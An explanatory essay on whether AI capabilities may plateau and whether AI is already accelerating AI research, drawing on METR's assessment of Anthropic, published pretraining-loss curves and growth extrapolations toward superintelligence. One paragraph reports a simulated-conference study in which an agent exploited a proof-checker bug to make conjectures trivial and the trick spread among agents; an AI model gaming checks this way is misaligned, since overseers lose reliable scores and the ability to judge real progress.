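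Some faults in AI models could come from the training method itself. Models may make things up because training text does not mark which statements are uncertain. A model that learns to act by reading about other people's actions can also misunderstand the effects of its own actions. If the present approach cannot fix such faults, more computing power will not remove them.

The limitations of neural networks have so far become less severe with each generation, and the networks have passed human experts in parts of mathematics. The human brain also shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, so if progress stalled below that level, the cause would be the method and not a physical limit. Such a plateau would be temporary, but it could last a long time, since ending it might take a fundamentally new approach, and Genewein and colleagues consider the timing of one almost impossible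 to predict.

### Training data

Developers may run out of high-quality human text before the end of the decade. Models can write more, but repeatedly and naively training a model on its own output can make it worse. It works better to have the model spend extra computation improving its answers, then train the next model on the improved answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go through a similar loop, in which it learned by playing against itself. A shortage of human text therefore does not limit models to human level on tasks where they can practise and find out whether they succeeded.

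In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) describe brain functions that shape people's behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so AI might not learn them from more text. Their examples include judging one's own thinking, switching flexibly between approaches and learning throughout life. They argue that current benchmarks largely fail to measure these functions, and that the large neuroscience datasets that might help train AI in them do not exist yet.

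If they are right, AI could level off below human ability in these areas while passing it elsewhere. But an AI doesn't have to work like a brain to get the same results. Reinforcement learning rewards success however a model achieves it, so the missing data matter most for skills that developers can't reward directly.

The abstraction barrier would be a deeper limit. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that AI trained on human ideas can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones. The DeepMind report considers it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on text from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity.

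No single human of that period could have done so either, because physics took centuries of work and experiments by many people. The example therefore does not distinguish AI from individual humans. It better supports the claim that new concepts require contact with the physical world. If that claim is true, AI might pass human level but then advance only as fast as its experiments, a bottleneck that would slow growth without capping it.

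### What many copies could do

A group of AIs could keep becoming more capable even if each one did not necessarily improve. If individual systems stopped at human level while computing power kept growing, companies could run millions of copies and divide problems among them. Genewein and colleagues think the number of copies alone might be enough for superintelligence.

The cost of running an AI of a given ability would also keep falling. If it dropped to a quarter of its level each year, a cautious estimate, a job that now takes $1 billion of computing would cost about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten.

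Whether running more copies of a model can make up for its limited ability depends on the problem. Copies of one model lack the variety of skills that helps human groups. Tadepalli's comparison with first-year students also still applies, because adding members to a group may not help with a problem that none of them can understand. A plateau at human level would therefore delay superhuman AI mostly on problems that can't be divided into manageable parts.

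Two of the other frictions could stall growth at any level of capability. Research gets harder as a field matures, and keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that just over a year of growth in effective compute at recent rates could support 18 times as many AI researchers, although those researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Governments could also cap capability after an accident or a public backlash, but economic and military competition would discourage this.

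### Tasks without checkable answers

Much recent progress relied on reinforcement learning with automatic checking. A computer that can recognise a correct proof or a working program can supply almost unlimited feedback. Automatic feedback is much harder to provide when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results. In their own first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote on open-ended questions. METR's November results on judgment tasks also suggest this gap.

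The gap between the checkable and open-ended tasks an AI can handle can grow even when its open-ended ability is not levelling off. Suppose an AI can handle checkable tasks of 40 hours and open-ended tasks of one hour, and both lengths double every 3.6 months. A year later they are about 400 hours and 10 hours. The gap has grown from 39 hours to 390, although the AI improved at the same rate on both. Open-ended ability has reached a ceiling only if the length of the open-ended tasks stops rising.

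One small test suggests that models' research judgment may still be improving. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models from a three-year period attempted the same research-reproduction task. Pass-or-fail grading made the ability seem to appear suddenly, but a finer measure showed steady progress. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked impossible to verify. Rejected papers and failed judgment tasks could hide similar progress. But this is one task, and reproducing known research gives a model a much clearer target than choosing what to study.

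Another reply is that AI research is itself largely checkable. Researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or whether a new training method improves a model's predictions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

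That is direct evidence that newer models help more with at least one measurable piece of AI research. But METR had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, and humans guided the work. A checkable result is also less useful when each check is slow. Every task in RSI Bench has a score, yet the best model made little progress on the pretraining tasks. No program can quickly grade research taste, which drives most of the later acceleration in the AI Futures Project's model.

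Automatic checks can also fail as AI gets better at exploiting them. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it turn a problem into a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents. Others objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Without a reliable check, scores can keep rising after ability has levelled off, and humans may be unable to notice once the work is too hard for them to judge.

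This ceiling seems the most likely of the candidates to limit AI before it is superhuman at virtually everything. It would leave AI far above humans in mathematics and programming but below them in judgment. How long that lasted would depend on whether AIs doing research could use their skills in fields where answers can be checked to find a way to train judgment. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers graded the papers in detail instead of only accepting or rejecting them, the results could show whether judgment is improving slowly or not at all.

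## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI contributes to AI research, because the companies that use it most usually publish little about their work. But in late 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures on how well their models predict text. These figures suggest that progress has sped up at both companies. It is harder to tell whether AI is the main cause and whether progress will keep accelerating.

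### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates.

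| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It gave two possible reasons why the result was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

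METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from the old rate of progress to 1.9 times that rate, progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplies that by about 1.6.

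METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested AI might soon be able to.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is hard to evaluate because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic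 progress and forecasts for future models, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more on the cause of the acceleration than on its size, and there are some reasons for caution. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the result covers tasks with clear answers, where Naam found the widest gap between test scores and everyday work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

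Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

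Some well-informed forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much depends on the break point

To measure an acceleration like this, an analyst can fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date, called the break point, and another to the scores after it, then compare their slopes. When the later line includes only a few models, the choice of break point can greatly change the answer. Anthropic published results for different break points when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

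| Break at the release of | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only two months. Anthropic's best score rose by roughly 8 points in that time, so a single unusually good model determines the slope. The next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend. The slope of 28.8 has held up much better. With another half-year of models, METR's trend is about 29 points a year.

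Anthropic said in April that it was confident the gains it had identified came from human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. If so, a feedback loop did not drive the first part of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but METR's reasons for thinking that AI later became the main cause are redacted.

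Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and argues that the public models alone could still show a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, adds more every year, so the smaller the lasting change in slope, the weaker the evidence that AI is speeding up research.

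Another possible explanation for the acceleration involves no feedback from AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) responded to the METR assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has run since 2024, by looking at each company's public scores separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. Nobody credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. Anthropic may have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

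The argument also fits Epoch AI's public test, in which separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models predicted scores best. But it does not fit Anthropic's history perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 7.6 points higher on AECI than its predecessor, despite almost the same pretraining, so Anthropic was gaining a lot from reinforcement learning well before its trend changed.

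### Cotra's arithmetic

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated the size of this speedup for researchers.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of two rates, c for training compute and s for software efficiency. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, software must grow at a rate of 2(s + c) − c, which is

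(2 + c/s) times its old rate

If software and training compute used to contribute equally, software progress is now three times as fast as before. If software contributed twice as much as compute, it is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. If algorithms have dominated recent progress, as Kaplan has said, the lower half of that range is more likely.

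Software progress in turn depends on labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally and combine in a Cobb–Douglas formula. If the supply of computing power follows its previous trend, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary increase in labour is around tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

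A tenfold increase here means that every researcher gets as much done in a day as they otherwise would in ten, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. It does not mean ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the same test for a fourfold gain, which is whether the company would be equally happy to have AI or to have no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour. In April 2026, it described even that gain as very unlikely.

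### Whether a tenfold gain is believable

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from internal models, close to Cotra's figure. Other estimates are much lower, but also older.

| Source | Period | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey of technical workers, value of work | March 2025 | 1.3-fold |
| The same survey | March 2026 | 2-fold |
| Informal poll of Anthropic staff | April 2026 | 4-fold |
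| Kwa's estimate from merged code | April–June 2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff | autumn 2026 | 12-fold |

Self-reports are poor evidence for the exact size of a gain. In the survey METR (2026) published in May, people said AI made them three times as fast but at most doubled the value of their work. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey had too few participants, coarse questions and problems with framing. The April poll had 130 responses from staff who chose to take part. Kwa (2026) instead used a record of actual work, but only for the second quarter, and the central estimate covers only coding agents.

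Anthropic also drew a very different conclusion from its fourfold figure. In April it estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress by making researchers more productive would take a gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of labour, that power is about 0.19, and a 12-fold productivity gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast.

Both calculations can therefore fit METR's assessment. In Cotra's arithmetic, a tenfold gain in labour doubles progress. In Anthropic's, a 12-fold gain produces the 1.6-fold speed-up that remains after accounting for non-AI causes. But their forecasts are very different. Under the square-root rule, another tenfold gain in labour would multiply the speed of software progress by about 3.2, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Under Anthropic's April estimate, it would multiply the speed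 of overall progress by only 1.5.

### Superintelligence within a year

In Cotra's extrapolation, if researchers already do ten days' work in a day, they build the next generation of AI sooner, and that generation speeds them up further. This loop leads to superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside forecasts, including those of the *AI 2027* team.

The extrapolation, which Cotra rightly calls naive, depends on acceleration compounding. METR's assessment does not establish that it does, because a feedback loop too weak to keep raising the speed of research could still have raised it this far.

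Some other extrapolations of Anthropic's data are nearly as fast. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. Todd's estimate is based on the company's figures for automating its own research. It depends less on compounding because it extends a trend in the work AI does. But an AI that leads research is still some way short of superintelligence, and how long it takes to get from one to the other depends on the growth exponent.

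### The loss figures OpenAI published

Pretraining loss measures something much narrower than AECI does. A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short piece of text). Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 means a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, and 0.761 means about 47%.

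On 22 November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Writing for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on the method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

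The fall is even more striking in light of scaling laws, which describe how loss depends on effective compute. A common form is

L = E + a·C^(−b)

where L is loss, C is effective compute, a and b are constants, and E is a floor below which loss cannot go. If C grows at a steady percentage rate g, loss falls at a speed of b·g·(L − E). This speed shrinks as loss approaches the floor, so steady growth in effective compute should make the curve flatten. For loss to fall seven times as fast at a lower level, g must have risen at least sevenfold.

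If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year before 2026, it would now have to be growing more than ten-million-fold a year to explain the break, and that is hardly believable. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, 17-fold a year would be enough. The size of the break therefore suggests that OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining grew unusually slowly before 2026, as well as unusually fast afterwards.

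### AI, computing power or recovery

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues this in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, in March 2026, a model internally named Spud arrived, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and had far more computing power available than its earlier models had used. Gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run of three or four months.

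The older scores support the idea of a stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. A steady fall of only about 0.05 a year since late 2022 would have brought loss to its present level.

Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Ord has suggested that the shape might be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the newer method fits more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, which would hide some of the improvement in those years. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole bend is an artefact.

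More computing power is a plausible cause at OpenAI, especially as part of the recovery gw describes. It is a much weaker explanation at Anthropic, where METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

The evidence that AI caused OpenAI's break is weaker. The share of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to AI coding rose 100-fold, which shows that its staff use AI much more, but not that they get more done. Most of that rise also came after February. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, but that would be too late to explain a fall that began in early 2026.

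Recovery from a stall is the most convincing explanation for the size of the break, though AI may also have contributed. If this explanation is right, the steep fall in loss should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. There is no sign of the fall ending yet. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which puts it about two months ahead of Astra at the recent pace.

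### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss figures. Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the values.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
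| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the best internal model, about twice as fast. If the earlier period starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, its rate is 0.016 a year, and the later decline was 2.7 times as fast. Loss fell less regularly among released models alone. Fable 5.1 was still at 0.248 in August, while Fable 5.2 is at 0.237.

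According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. That fits gw's account of a stall at OpenAI.

Anthropic's curve also helps to test nostalgebraist's explanation. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and does not affect the base model's loss, so its late arrival could raise Anthropic's AECI scores but could not make the loss fall faster. If the twofold acceleration in loss is real, it must have another cause, possibly AI assistance or better human research.

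### Why loss and capability scores disagree

METR found no break in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index at the time when OpenAI's base models may have begun improving seven times as fast. One might expect such a speedup to produce a similar break in capability scores. The figures that 机器之心 took from Anthropic's charts show that loss and capability are only loosely connected.

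| Model | Loss, on its developer's scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, while GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite its clearly lower loss. Kaplan attributes such differences to large-scale reinforcement learning. He concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

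On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed a more specific possible explanation. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. On benchmarks, a model can usually write many tokens before it answers, and some models gain more from this than others. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can therefore score higher even if it predicts individual tokens no better. OpenAI's models have improved in both ways, but in different proportions at different times.

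This would explain how capability rose before 2026 while loss stayed flat. If loss fell much faster in 2026 while the indices stayed on trend, either the gains from longer reasoning slowed or better prediction raised the scores less than expected. So even if loss is falling seven times as fast, AI capability is not necessarily growing seven times as fast, and the AECI figures are the better guide to overall progress.

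### Which growth exponents the data exclude

Suppose first that Anthropic's acceleration was smooth and followed the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p, with p above 1 and A standing for effective compute. The percentage growth rate is then inversely proportional to the time left until the curve becomes infinite. The middle of METR's earlier period is 15.5 months before the middle of its later one, which is mid-April 2026. If growth was s times as fast in the later period, the time left in mid-April was

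15.5/(s − 1) months

This converts to the exponent in the table if we assume that AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute and that effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period.

| Speed-up | Growth exponent | Curve becomes infinite in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.03 | 2039 |
| 1.4 | 1.10 | mid-2029 |
| 1.9 | 1.16 | September 2027 |
| 2.9 | 1.22 | December 2026 |

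METR's whole range of speed-ups corresponds to exponents only slightly above 1. But the dates differ by more than twelve years, because the present pace is so fast that a small change in the exponent shifts them a lot.

Recent scores rule out the curve for 2.9. On that curve AECI would have risen by about 30 points between mid-September and mid-November, but Anthropic's best internal model gained 4.5. An exponent of 1.5 fits even worse, since it would have made growth about eight times as fast between the two periods. *AI 2027* also uses an exponent of 1.5, but applies it to uplift. The scores don't refute that, because the matching exponent for effective compute would be lower if uplift rises more slowly than effective compute.

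The curve for 1.9 is harder to test. It predicts a gain of 11 points between mid-August and mid-November, while a constant 29 points a year would give about 7. The best internal model gained 10.5 points, but 6 of them came in the first month, and gains on an accelerating curve should grow each month. Three scores are too few to choose between the curves.

Progress may instead have doubled in speed once, because of Mythos or a late gain from reinforcement learning, and been steady since. In that case, p is 1 and only k has changed. The data fit this about as well as they fit a smooth curve. The exponent could also be below 1, if human staff or computing power for experiments grew fast enough to hide the slowdown.

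For a takeoff driven by software alone, the exponent that matters is the one with computing power fixed, and here the data exclude very little. Suppose Anthropic's researchers really do have 12 times as much labour. With equal weights, the production function for labour and computing power then gives these speeds for software research:

| Substitution parameter ρ | Speed with 12 times the labour | Long-run growth exponent |
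|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| −0.4 | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.05 |

We again use Davidson and Houlden's median values for the exponents. Cotra's estimate that software progress is 2 to 3 times as fast as before counts against a ρ of −1. It fits −0.4 and −0.2 well, and 0 about as well once we account for new ideas getting harder to find. These three values imply similar speeds today, but progress later slows if ρ is negative and accelerates slightly if it is 0.

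Davidson reaches a similar judgment by dividing the loop into three steps: better AI adds research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort brings progress. The METR assessment led Davidson to think that the first effect is much stronger than expected, the second slightly stronger, and the third somewhat stronger. Only the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps, now looks wrong. Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way".

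Another half-year of AECI scores would make it much easier to tell whether Anthropic's overall progress is still accelerating. Between mid-November 2026 and mid-May 2027, Anthropic's best internal score would rise by about 15 points at a constant pace and by about 37 on the curve for 1.9. That difference is large enough to see even in noisy scores, though Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run could make an accelerating trend look flatter for a while.
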